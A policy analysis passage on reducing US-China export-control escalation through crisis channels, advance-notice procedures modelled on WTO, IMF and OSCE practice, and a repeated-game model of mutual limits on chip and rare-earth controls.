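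### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and both began work the following spring. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Duty officers work around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats, which set out, for example, the type of missile a country is about to test and the planned launch date. The fields are numbered, so an officer in Moscow can understand most of a message before anyone translates it.

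The officers who staff the US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres do not negotiate, so each government can send many messages without worrying that one will be taken as a concession. Under the New START nuclear treaty alone, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 messages by early 2023. Russia then suspended the treaty and stopped sending most of those notices, but it kept giving notice of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. The centres kept operating through the dispute because they served several agreements.

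An export control version would need perhaps a dozen fields, including the legal basis of the measure, the items and customs codes, the destinations, the start date, whether it covers goods already in transit, and whom to contact with questions. The most valuable field would identify the measure it responds to, if any, but this is also the field governments would least like to fill in. In November 2026, American officials could have learned from it whether China's robot controls were a reply to the remote-access rule.

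### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The American and Soviet arrangements worked when both governments wanted them. US-China military lines have a poorer record. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not return his calls. The defence ministries opened a dedicated telephone link in 2008, but each call needs the other side's consent.

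On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers. China declined, later saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China had already broken off several dialogues in August 2022 to punish the United States for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. CSIS reports that senior officers did not talk again until December 2023, after Biden and Xi had met.

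One reason is that Chinese officers rarely have authority to speak before the political leadership has decided on a position. Another is that Beijing has long suspected that safety arrangements mainly make it easier for American forces to patrol near its coast. MOFCOM could suspect an export control channel in the same way, since a channel that calms every reaction to American rules makes those rules easier to impose. But Washington now has as many questions about China's controls as Beijing has about American ones, which makes the bargain more even than it would have been in 2022.

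### Two weeks with an incidents agreement

The two weeks after the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 are a good test of what an incidents agreement for export controls could do. Such an agreement might require each agency to send the other a standard form as soon as it publishes a measure. Written questions would get a first answer within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and neither side would retaliate before the first answer was due. The officials in charge could exempt named civilian transactions for up to 30 days, and they would meet once a year to review what went wrong.

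On Monday 29 September, BIS sends its form with the rule, stating that the rule covers companies of every nationality, takes effect immediately and is not a response to any Chinese measure. If the docket number does show that BIS had a version on file in May, the official in charge can add that the agency began work on the rule months before the Madrid talks.

On Tuesday 30 September, MOFCOM asks whether the rule covers Nexperia and whether the American negotiators in Madrid knew that it was coming. BIS can answer the first question immediately but has to send the second to the White House, and Beijing would learn something even from a reply that avoided it. The Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia the same day. No Dutch official is on the line, so the agreement would need a way to bring in a third government, or The Hague would have to use the EU's dialogue with China.

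China begins an eight-day public holiday on 1 October, and the US government partly shuts down because Congress has not passed a budget. MOFCOM and BIS both need duty officers who work regardless, as the hotline's operators did. When China bars exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations during the holiday, US and EU officials ask whether civilian orders can continue. MOFCOM in fact announced exemptions on 1 November, and it could have offered them three or four weeks sooner. BIS could similarly have widened the temporary licence it had issued with the Affiliates Rule, which covered some affiliates in friendly countries.

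On Wednesday 8 October, Washington lists another 16 Chinese companies. BIS explains on its form that the case concerns American parts in drones used by Iran's allies and is unrelated to the Affiliates Rule. Beijing may not believe this, but it now has to check before assuming that the two are parts of one plan.

With a crisis channel in place, MOFCOM would have sent forms with its six export control announcements on Thursday 9 October, and the dated receipts would have settled whether it told Washington. American officials would have asked whether a car containing one Chinese magnet needed a Chinese licence. In reality, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff the next day. Greer said that Washington had asked for a call as soon as it learned of the rules and that Beijing had put it off. The two sides held working-level talks only on 13 October. An answer within 24 hours might just have arrived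 before Trump's threat, but a 72-hour deadline would have been too long.

The agreement would probably have spared the carmakers some of the disruption, since neither government wanted to stop their production. It is less likely to have stopped China's October rules, because Beijing had prepared them well in advance and they gave it concessions to offer at the Busan summit three weeks later. A prompt explanation of the Affiliates Rule might have persuaded Beijing to issue fewer rules or to start with a narrower one.

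### Bargaining, punishment and deliberate escalation

When Raimondo announced the 2023 exchange, Republican critics objected to discussing export controls with China at all, fearing that discussion would lead to bargaining over them. She had to defend the exchange as a way of sharing information. But cabinet members negotiated the first US concessions on export controls in London in June 2025 without the officials who ran the exchange, which shows that governments can bargain over security without a crisis channel.

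The power to pause a measure is riskier than the talks themselves. China could ask for an exemption every time, and American officials who want to avoid a dispute could get used to agreeing. A short time limit, a requirement to name the transaction and a report to Congress would make that harder. BIS should also avoid discussing smuggling investigations on the line, because a detailed answer about a suspect buyer would warn the buyer.

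Beijing's record makes it likely that a government would sometimes suspend the channel as a punishment. One remedy is to give each side something it would lose by doing so. Inspections of Chinese buyers do this, because American officials get access and Chinese companies get off the Unverified List. Licences are riskier to include, because the government that issues them can withhold them, and the one that needs them then has to keep asking. Exchanging standard forms takes little effort and favours neither side, so it is most likely to continue through a quarrel, as the missile notices between Washington and Moscow did.

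A crisis channel cannot prevent an escalation that a government wants. In February 1988, sixteen years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea. The Soviet captains radioed a warning first. The dispute was over whether the American ships had a right to be there, not a failure to communicate, and the two governments settled it the following year by signing a joint interpretation of the law on passage through coastal waters. Washington could at least be sure that the bumping was intentional, and a government that ignores a working crisis channel similarly shows that it is acting deliberately.

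### Keeping export controls out of the AI talks

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue against adding export controls to the AI dialogue, which already has the two presidents' backing. They want technical staff to compare methods for testing models and preventing misuse, with neither side making its safety work conditional on a concession from the other. Including export controls would turn this into a negotiation. Leaving them out also makes the talks easier to defend in Washington, because people who want much tighter chip controls can still support the talks. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, supports both the talks and much tighter controls.

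The governments' earlier AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, supports their argument. The United States sent technical experts and China sent mainly foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to political and trade complaints. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation, which strongly objected to the chip controls. Greer has since said that chip controls were not on the agenda of the 2026 talks, according to Huxiu.

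China has less reason to accept the separation of AI safety talks from export controls, because it sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold back the AI industry whose safety it is supposed to discuss. Chinese officials will also keep raising the controls in AI meetings as long as they have nowhere better to do so. This is a reason to build a separate channel for export controls as well as ruling the subject out of AI meetings.

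Some AI incidents will still involve export controls. If a Chinese company loses control of a model it trained on restricted American chips in Malaysia, an honest alert to Washington could reveal that someone broke the remote-access rule. BIS could then use the alert to put the company on the Entity List, and the next company would keep quiet. The United States could promise not to use alerts as evidence in export control cases. Congress would dislike that promise, but without it China would have good reason to hold back the warnings the AI channel is meant to carry.

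## Advance notice and review of new controls

Advance notice means telling affected governments about a measure before it takes effect. It would let them ask questions while the issuing government could still change the rule, whereas officials on a crisis channel answer questions about a rule their government has already published. The United States and China have no agreement that requires either to give advance notice.

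### How Washington and Beijing announce controls

Most American regulators have to publish a draft rule, take comments and then wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from all three steps, and BIS relied on that exemption in November 2026 when it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The agency can still publish a draft, as it did in July 2024 with a proposal to widen controls on foreign military and intelligence users. For chips, it has preferred to issue interim final rules that bind companies at once and to take comments afterwards.

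The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on Monday 16 November 2026 and put it into force that Thursday. The public has 60 days from that day to comment. BIS answered the comments on its 2022 chip rule a year later, but it has been slower with the Affiliates Rule. Thirteen months after issuing that rule, BIS wrote that it "did not consider" the comments when extending the rule's suspension and would address them in a future rule.

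The remote-access rule also named Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries as diversion risks. On 17 November Singapore's ministries said they were "studying the details" and had been talking to American authorities about the rule's scope, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). They did not say whether those talks began before the rule was published. A spokesperson defended Singapore as a "trusted international business hub", according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). On 6 December Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was still asking two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

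China usually gives exporters some time before new controls take effect. It allowed 29 days for its controls on gallium and germanium in 2023 and on legged robots in 2026, but none for its ban on supplies to Japan's military.

Beijing's claim that it warned other governments about the October 2025 rules is hard to confirm. On 12 October MOFCOM said it had notified "relevant countries and regions" before announcing the rules. Two days later it said it had notified the United States "before the implementation of these measures", according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*. Several of the rules were not due to start for weeks, so a message sent after the announcement would fit the second statement but not the first. The difference may just be loose wording. Greer said "we were not notified", according to Maritime Professional's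 *USTR and China Yet to Discuss New Export Controls by Phone* (2025).

Other partners did not publicly back either account. European Newsroom reported that the European Commission was "concerned" and "studying the details", which officials might say whether or not they had received a vague warning. South Korea's trade minister asked China for stronger dialogue channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *Trade Minister Yeo Han-koo Voices Concerns to China Over Hanwha Ocean Sanctions*. E&E News' *China imposes export controls on critical minerals ahead of Xi-Trump meet* reported that the rules came without notice. If China did send a message, it evidently did not prepare its partners for the rules.

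### Notice of product rules and trade restrictions

The WTO has the fullest notice procedure, for technical regulations, which are compulsory product rules such as a limit on lead in toys. Suppose Brazil drafts one for phone chargers that departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Brazil notifies the other members through the WTO while it can still change the draft. It names the products and briefly explains its objective and reasons.
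2. Any member may ask for the full text and comment in writing. The committee that oversees the agreement recommends allowing at least 60 days, a standard recorded in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017).
3. Brazil discusses the comments if asked and takes them into account, but need not accept them.
4. A member that is still unhappy can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee, and can raise it again at later meetings.
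5. Brazil normally leaves six months between publishing the final rule and enforcing it.

A government facing an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security may skip the draft stage. It must then notify the other governments as soon as it adopts the rule, explain the urgency and take comments afterwards. It never has to disclose information if it considers doing so contrary to its essential security interests.

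Members send more than 4,000 of these notices a year, including updates, though nobody can count the rules they fail to report. The system works partly because Brazil wants foreign factories to adapt to its charger rule before the rule takes effect. A government restricting chips usually wants to prevent early adaptation, because a buyer that adapts early may escape the control.

The WTO has a separate procedure for quantitative restrictions, which include export bans and most export licensing but not export taxes. Under a 2012 decision, members submit a full list every two years and report changes as soon as possible, and no later than six months after they take effect. The notice gives the products and customs codes, the national law, and the WTO provision that the member relies on, which for a chip control would probably be the security exception. The WTO's *How to notify Quantitative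 Restrictions (QR)* assigns a code to each type of measure, such as "NAL X" for non-automatic export licensing.

Other WTO members can question a restriction in the Committee on Market Access. They can also report a restriction that the country imposing it has not reported. CAREC's *WTO Notification Requirements*, training material from a Central Asian cooperation programme, calls this "reverse notification". It would suit a country such as Malaysia, which could have a control formally recorded without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

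Compliance with WTO notification rules was poor early in the pandemic. In April 2020 the WTO's secretariat found that 46 members, counting the EU as one, had restricted exports in response to the pandemic, but only 13 had notified new restrictions. Even notifications made on time would come too late for a dispute like the one in 2025, when only 31 days passed between the Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce.

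### Notice of food export bans

A country that imports its grain is vulnerable to suppliers' export restrictions, much like a carmaker that depends on Chinese magnets. Article 12 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture requires a member planning to restrict food exports to consider the effect on importers' food security. The member must also notify the agriculture committee in writing "as far in advance as practicable", state the measure's nature and expected duration, and, on request, consult any importer with a substantial interest. Developing countries are exempt unless they are net exporters of the food in question.

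Article 12 of the WTO Agreement on Agriculture sets no minimum number of days, so a government can argue that no notice was practicable. India banned most wheat exports on 13 May 2022, effective the same day, and American wheat futures rose by almost 6 per cent when trading resumed.

After food price spikes in 2007–08 and 2010, the G20 created the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011. It collects figures on production, trade and stocks of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and publishes regular assessments. When the market looks dangerous, its Rapid Response Forum brings senior officials together to compare information and discuss their plans, but it cannot forbid export bans. Officials conferred in 2012 after drought ruined much of the American maize crop, and the big exporters avoided a repeat of the 2008 bans, though plentiful rice probably helped as much as the meetings. In 2022,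 after Russia invaded Ukraine, export restrictions at their peak covered about 17 per cent of the calories traded worldwide.

A similar system for rare earths could publish monthly exports, licence approvals and waiting times. Stocks would be harder to cover, because few governments would reveal how many weeks' supply of dysprosium their missile manufacturers hold. A rival could use that figure to work out how long an embargo would have to last.

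### The IMF's thirty-day rule

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may not normally restrict payments for everyday international trade without the IMF's approval. Financial sanctions restrict such payments, so in August 1952 the IMF adopted a special procedure for them. The IMF's *Payments Restrictions for Security Reasons* gives two reasons: the IMF was not a suitable place to debate military and political motives, and nobody could precisely separate those motives from economic ones.

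A member planning a restriction that it judges to be solely for national or international security should notify the IMF beforehand whenever possible. Otherwise, it should give notice as soon as circumstances permit, ordinarily within 30 days of imposing the restriction. The IMF immediately passes the notice to its executive directors, who represent the members. Unless the IMF tells the member within 30 days that it doubts the security purpose, the member may assume that the IMF has no objection. A member that wants certainty can ask for a decision before acting.

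This is a compromise between the American view that each state judges its own security and the WTO panels' view that someone else must check that judgment. The government judges first, and its judgment stands unless the institution questions it.

Governments use the procedure. An IMF catalogue entry dated 30 January 1986, *Notification by the United States of Restrictions Imposed for Security Reasons*, records an American notice and a complaint from Libya. President Reagan had ordered sanctions on Libya 23 days earlier. *United Kingdom—Notification of Restrictions Under Executive Board Decision No. 144* (Riach, 2022) lists British sanctions programmes for 24 countries and eight themes, such as cyber activity and chemical weapons. It describes the purpose of most programmes in a sentence or two. The entry for Russia lists no banks or sums of money.

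The British notice is dated 12 May 2022, eleven weeks after Britain began its large expansion of sanctions on Russia. Unless an earlier notice covered those measures, it missed the usual 30-day deadline. It was also for official use only, which makes compliance hard for outsiders to measure. The procedure is nevertheless the best fit of the four for export controls, because it was designed for governments that will not discuss their secrets or ask permission. The deadline would need to be shorter, since in October 2025 Trump threatened a new tariff within a day of China's announcement.

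### Forty-two days' warning of military exercises

The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), meant to stop one army from mistaking another's exercise for an attack. According to the European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the western front*, member states must announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 or more troops, and invite observers if it involves 13,000 or more. The notice gives the exercise's purpose, dates, location, level of command and size. A government may hold a surprise exercise to test its troops' readiness, but it must notify the others when the troops start moving.

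The document also covers unannounced activities. A state worried by unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.

Russia has exploited the thresholds for years. They apply to troops under a single operational command, so a government can, on paper, divide one large exercise into several small ones. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Belarus gave notice of 12,700 Russian and Belarusian troops, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers, according to War on the Rocks. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* estimated the real total at 100,000. The official figure for Zapad 2025 was again below the observer threshold, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank. Belarus planned to invite observers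 anyway, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise*.

Export control agencies could also split their actions to stay below a notice threshold. If the United States had to give notice only when it added 25 or more Chinese organisations to the Entity List at once, neither of its additions of 23 and 11 in September 2025 would have required notice, though they came four days apart and totalled 34. A notice agreement should therefore add together all the actions an agency takes against one country within, say, 30 days.

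The duty to answer questions under the Vienna Document failed in February 2022, when Ukraine asked Russia to explain the forces near its border. Russia did not reply in time, stayed away from the meeting and then invaded. In 2023 it also refused to take part in the annual exchange of military data. The Arms Control Association quoted Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, as saying that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". The Russian delegation to the OSCE, in turn, complained that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands did not intend to invite it to visits under the document, and called Russia's own steps countermeasures.

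According to the OSCE, the states also agreed to reassess and reissue the document at least every five years, but the current version dates from 2011. The old text stays in force until it is replaced, so a state that dislikes every proposed change can keep it by waiting.

### What the target can do with a warning

The strongest reason to withhold notice is that the target will stockpile. On 3 July 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Its exports of germanium products jumped in July. In August, customs recorded no exports of either metal's products while exporters waited for licences.

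Something similar happened with lithography machines. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, published the rule in June and applied it from September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of that year to 46 per cent in the third. Not all of this was stockpiling, because ASML was also working through old orders and many of the machines were less advanced models that the rule did not cover. But the increase still gives governments a reason to worry about long notice periods.

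The longer the notice, the more a buyer can stockpile before a control takes effect. Suppose a company normally receives 3,000 AI chips a month, or 100 a day, and can triple its purchases once it hears of a control. Thirty days' notice gives it 6,000 extra chips, which is two months' supply. Three days' notice gives it 600, or six days' supply. A distributor with a full warehouse could undermine the control more by shipping everything at once.

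It also depends on the product:

| Export | What the buyer gains from 30 days' notice |
|---|---|
| Software and design files | Potentially everything, since copying takes hours |
| Lithography machines | A few extra machines that may run for decades |
| AI chips | Weeks or months of extra supply, useful for several years |
| Rare-earth magnets | A stock that lasts until the factory uses it up |
| Photoresists | Less, because many deteriorate within about a year |

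For software and know-how, the objection is close to decisive. For magnets, its strength depends on the control's purpose. If China wants to keep magnets out of missiles, a stockpile at a German car factory does no harm, and it would keep the factory open while officials process a licence. The same stockpile would reduce China's leverage over Germany, which matters if leverage is the purpose. The EU is already trying to build such reserves through a plan for joint purchasing and stockpiling, which the Commission announced the same month China issued its October rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, EPRS 2025).

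Both governments have accepted far more stockpiling than a month's notice would allow. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 2025 to January 2027, which gave subsidiaries of listed companies 14 months to buy goods that the rule would have restricted. China's suspension likewise gave foreign buyers time to prepare, as Bloomberg's *China’s Year-Long Rare Earths Truce Offers Near-Term Relief* (2025) observed. Since both governments thought the truce was worth this stockpiling, they would struggle to argue that three days' notice would be ruinous.

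Secrecy is also less effective than the objection implies. Rumours of the Affiliates Rule circulated for months. When a rule leaks, well-connected companies can stock up, while small manufacturers and friendly governments that respect official channels learn of it on the day it takes effect.

### Shorter notice, grace periods and expiry dates

A government could give a few named offices abroad two or three days' confidential notice of a new control. That would give a licensing official in The Hague or Kuala Lumpur time to ask which factories the rule covers, but would be too short for most buyers to arrange large new deliveries. Officials in the target country might still warn their companies immediately. The risk is therefore reasonable for magnets and most chips, but not for software, which companies could download before the control took effect.

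Explaining a new control only after it takes effect removes the risk that buyers will stockpile beforehand. The control starts on publication, and the government sends the explanatory form to other governments within the same hour. Finance ministries similarly raise tobacco duty on the evening they announce it, so that shops cannot stock up at the old rate. The drawback is that a factory may stop production before anyone has read the explanation.

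Grace periods for existing business address the case of the factory. The remote-access rule gives existing data centres 90 days and, according to Morrison Foerster, gives some shipments already in transit 30 days. India's 2022 wheat ban made a similar exception for sales backed by a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) issued on or before the day of the ban. Some exporters produced backdated letters, and officials had to start checking them against the banks' records. A cap on quantity is harder to cheat. If a customer can receive each month only its monthly average from the previous year, a forged contract for a larger amount does not increase what it can receive.

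An expiry date helps keep a control from outlasting its reasons. Performance thresholds for chips go out of date within a few years, and an agency that has to renew a rule must at least look at it again. Experience with automatic expiry is mixed. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, so the yearly deadline has become a formality. The EU had to renew its main economic sanctions on Russia every six months by unanimous vote, and Hungary used the votes to bargain with the other members. Letting one agency renew a rule avoids this kind of veto. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, the agency should have to publish what the control has achieved, how many licences it has refused and whether the target now makes the product itself.

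An expiry date set during a negotiation, such as 10 January 2027, becomes a bargaining deadline. Setting the date two years after each control starts would spread reviews across the calendar and keep most of them away from summits.

### A one-page notice

The following notice is for an imaginary control by Country A on the most powerful AI chips. It goes to Country B, the main buyer, and to every country with factories that make the chips or data centres that use them.

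| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Licence requirement for data-centre AI chips with memory bandwidth of 10,000 gigabytes a second or more, and for computers containing them |
| Legal status | New requirement under the Export Control Act; existing entries unchanged |
| Customs codes | Part of 8542.31 (processors) and part of 8471.50 (processing units) |
| Destinations | All, except countries with equivalent controls |
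| Purpose | To keep the chips out of military supercomputers |
| Response to a foreign measure? | No |
| Notice delivered | 2 March, 09:00; confidential until publication |
| Published and in force | 5 March, 09:00 |
| Goods in transit | May arrive until 4 April if they left before publication |
| Existing civilian customers | Until 3 June, may receive their average monthly purchases of the previous year; deliveries after 2 March count towards this |
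| Software updates and repairs | Not affected |
| Licence policy | Case by case, with a decision within 60 days |
| Questions | Named duty officer; first answer in 24 hours, full answer in 72 |
| Comments | Until 4 May; written reply by 3 July |
| Expiry | Two years after entry into force, unless renewed after a published review |

In its notice, Country A leaves out the names of suspect buyers, the intelligence behind the control, its plans for inspections and any chips its companies have yet to announce. A rival might still guess something about these chips from the threshold. Almost everything else in the notice becomes public three days later.

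The line on existing customers does most to discourage stockpiling, because a customer that rushes to import 3,000 chips on 3 March uses up part of its allowance for the next three months. It would not stop a military buyer from buying through a civilian company that already has an allowance. If Country A thought that likely, it could drop the three days' notice and send the same page when it publishes the control.

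"Purpose" and "Response to a foreign measure?" are the entries most open to dishonesty. If a government answers "No" to the second and then offers to lift the control in exchange for soybean purchases, it will have to explain the contradiction. A blank entry would at least prompt the other side to ask. Either government could start sending these notices immediately without an agreement, since it would give up at most three days of secrecy.

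## Mutual limits: how they could hold and be verified

A government that sends a notice gives up only a few days of secrecy, but one that accepts a mutual limit must forgo a measure it would sometimes like to use. Suppose the United States promises to issue no new ownership rules as long as China decides civilian rare-earth licences within 45 days. No court could force either government to keep this bargain, so each will comply only while it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it.

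### When restraint pays

Game theorists analyse such bargains as a repeated game. In each round, two governments decide whether to keep a limit or break it, and each scores as follows:

| | The other keeps the limit | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Break it | 5 | 1 |

If the governments play only once, each does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. If they expect to play again, each can respond to a breach. If each side keeps the limit until the other breaks it, and then imposes controls in every later round, a government that breaks the limit gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, instead of the 3 per round it would get by keeping the limit.

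The choice depends on how much weight, *w*, a government gives the next round compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, while cheating is worth 5 + *w* + *w*² and so on. Restraint pays at least as well if:

**w ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5**

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is the gap between successful cheating and punishment.

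If cheating goes undetected for three rounds, the cheating government receives 5 in each of them before punishment starts. Restraint then requires *w*³ to be at least 0.5, so *w* must be at least about 0.79. If instead the cheating government has become self-sufficient, so that punishment leaves it with 2 rather than 1, the minimum *w* is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2), or 0.67. The table gives the totals for a government with a weight of 0.6.

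| Situation | Value of restraint | Value of cheating | Weight needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment after one round | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| Cheating unseen for three rounds | 7.5 | 10.3 | 0.79 |
| Self-sufficient cheat | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Unseen and self-sufficient | 7.5 | 10.9 | 0.87 |

The scores are invented, but slower detection and weaker punishment raise the bar for any scores in the same order.

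The weight a government gives the next round depends on its patience and on the chance that the deal survives until then. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the deal will collapse before the next round whatever it does, the weight is at most 0.75. A weight of 0.75 is enough to deter cheating that the other side would notice at once, but not cheating that would go unseen for three rounds.

The model also assumes that the victim never forgives, but in 2025 the two governments reached a truce a month after the Affiliates Rule. If punishment lasts only one round before restraint resumes, the cheat gains 2 and then loses 2, so any government that prefers the present even slightly will cheat. Two rounds of punishment deter a government whose weight on the future is at least 0.62. A quick truce therefore spares the carmakers but weakens the deterrent against the next breach. Under permanent punishment,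 one slow licence mistaken for cheating would end the agreement for good. A fixed penalty, such as six months of suspended benefits, would avoid both problems if it lasted long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

Mutual limits can also break down if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither side has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so neither can expect restraint in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The two governments first set the Busan truce at one year and then extended it to 10 January 2027. The truce avoids this problem only because both think they may extend it again.

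### Chips and rare earths in the model

How soon a government learns of a breach depends on what the limit covers. Washington and Beijing can both read a new rule on the day it appears, but a slowdown in rare-earth licensing takes weeks to show up in customs figures. Chip smuggling is harder to measure. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. With so wide a range, if China promised to stop smuggling in return for legal access to somewhat weaker chips, Washington would struggle to tell whether smuggling had even halved.

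The punishment can also lose force. Camba argues that China's rare-earth leverage weakens with use, because shortages raise prices and make rival mines and refineries worth building. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan found new suppliers and invested in projects abroad. Companies in Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan are now adding capacity that could reduce China's advantage if it opens as planned by the early 2030s. Stockpiles also delay the harm. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, so a six-month embargo might not stop those production lines.

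Camba expects American chip controls to last longer, because US and allied companies make about 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment and each new generation of chips moves the frontier. If that is right, the United States will eventually be the side that receives a payoff of 2 under punishment. Its bar would then rise to 0.67 while China's stayed at 0.5. Since an agreement lasts only if each government clears its own bar, American restraint would be harder to sustain, and Beijing would have good reason to seek a firm deal while its leverage is strong.

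Camba probably overstates the difference. In the IEA data, China still has most of the world's rare-earth refining in 2035, and Camba expects heavy rare earths such as dysprosium to be among the slowest to replace. China is also developing substitutes for American chips and design software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a game model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones allow constant evasion. Both governments have a selfish reason to hold back if using a chokepoint weakens it.

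### Promises that outlast a president

A deal also lasts only as long as the governments behind it support it. American presidents can impose most economic restrictions without asking Congress, and Fishman writes in *The Age of Economic Warfare* that they often prefer these restrictions to doing nothing or using force. By Fishman's count, every president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of the one before. The same discretion lets one president make a deal quickly and the next end it just as quickly. BIS can suspend a rule with one notice and restore it with another.

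Two bills in Congress, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would make it harder for a president to relax controls but not to add them. A mutual limit needs a check on adding controls, such as a law requiring the president to document a Chinese breach before restoring a suspended rule. Members of Congress who already think the president concedes too much are unlikely to vote for such a law.

Beijing has reason to doubt that American promises will last. Washington introduced new measures within two weeks of both the Geneva settlement and the Madrid talks. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear agreement that his predecessor had made with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Washington also doubts Chinese promises, since China bought far less than it had promised under a 2020 trade deal.

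Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, are more hopeful. They argue that the American system favours export controls led by the executive and the Chinese system favours state investment, but that political and commercial pressures at home restrain both governments. For instance, a chipmaker that loses Chinese customers will lobby against the next control. This restraint is real, but it protects industries with political influence more than buyers in third countries.

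Governments that distrust each other can also divide a deal into small instalments. If China releases a quarter's worth of rare-earth licences and the United States suspends a rule for the same quarter, neither can gain much by cheating before the other stops. In the model, a government that gives next year a weight of 0.7 gives next quarter a weight of about 0.91, which meets all four minimums in the table. But the benefit disappears if detection takes a year, because cheating would then go unseen for four instalments instead of one.

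### Guardrails, a convention and self-restraint

CSIS wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate guardrails on the standards for adding items to a control list, how organisations get on and off entity lists, checks on end users, and how far one country's rules apply in others. It argues that this would serve American interests. Allies that see Washington trade away a security control have less reason to join the next one. Foreign companies will design American parts out of their products if they think the supply could stop without warning. CSIS also expects China to gain advantages in more technologies, which would let it use the same methods against the United States more often.

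CSIS does not say what each side should concede, but under the model, limits that are easy to monitor would probably hold best. Listings are easy to monitor because both governments publish them. Each could promise to give a reason for every listing and to answer removal requests within six months. Extraterritorial reach is also easy to monitor where it depends on a numerical threshold. For example, China could agree not to revive its 0.1 per cent content threshold, and the United States could agree not to lower its 25 per cent threshold for ordinary civilian goods.

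End-user checks would be harder to negotiate. American officials already inspect Chinese buyers, but if China licenses magnets on condition that they are not used in missiles, it could ask to inspect American factories. Standards for listing items would be hardest, because a test such as "significant military use" would let each side include almost anything it liked.

Fishman describes a broader arrangement, "a kind of Geneva Convention for economic warfare", which would set explicit limits on coercive measures. Governments would also make agreements modelled on arms control to limit their use of their most powerful economic tools, and would publish doctrines to deter violations. The convention could protect supplies of medicine, for example, whatever the other side had done, while a cap on chip or magnet controls under an arms-control agreement could lapse if the other side broke its own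 cap.

Fishman considers this the hardest of three possible futures. It would need a level of agreement that the United States and China have failed to reach for years, and American presidents would have to restrain themselves in unprecedented ways. The other two are a world of rival economic blocs and one in which great powers strike whatever deals their leverage allows. Fishman thinks the Trump administration has come closest to the last, which gives even close allies a reason to reduce their dependence on the United States. The greatest danger of that future is that countries unable to rely on trade for resources may be more tempted to seize them by force.

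Both of these proposals need a rival's agreement, but Blanchard (2024), in *A Sanctions Guidebook for Policymakers*, sets out principles that a government can adopt alone. Blanchard, a former chief economist of the US State Department, wants officials to decide, before they impose a control, what it should achieve, how to measure success, what would justify escalation and when to give up. Critics say the US sanctions on Cuba, now about six decades old, have no clear end short of regime change. Blanchard also advises extra caution before any measure that changes beliefs about how Washington uses its economic power, and cites the October 2022 chip controls as an example, without calling them a mistake.

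In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 20 cases of American economic pressure. She proposes that every campaign have a "theory of restraint" that sets out what the United States will not do, alongside theories of how the campaign could succeed and fail.

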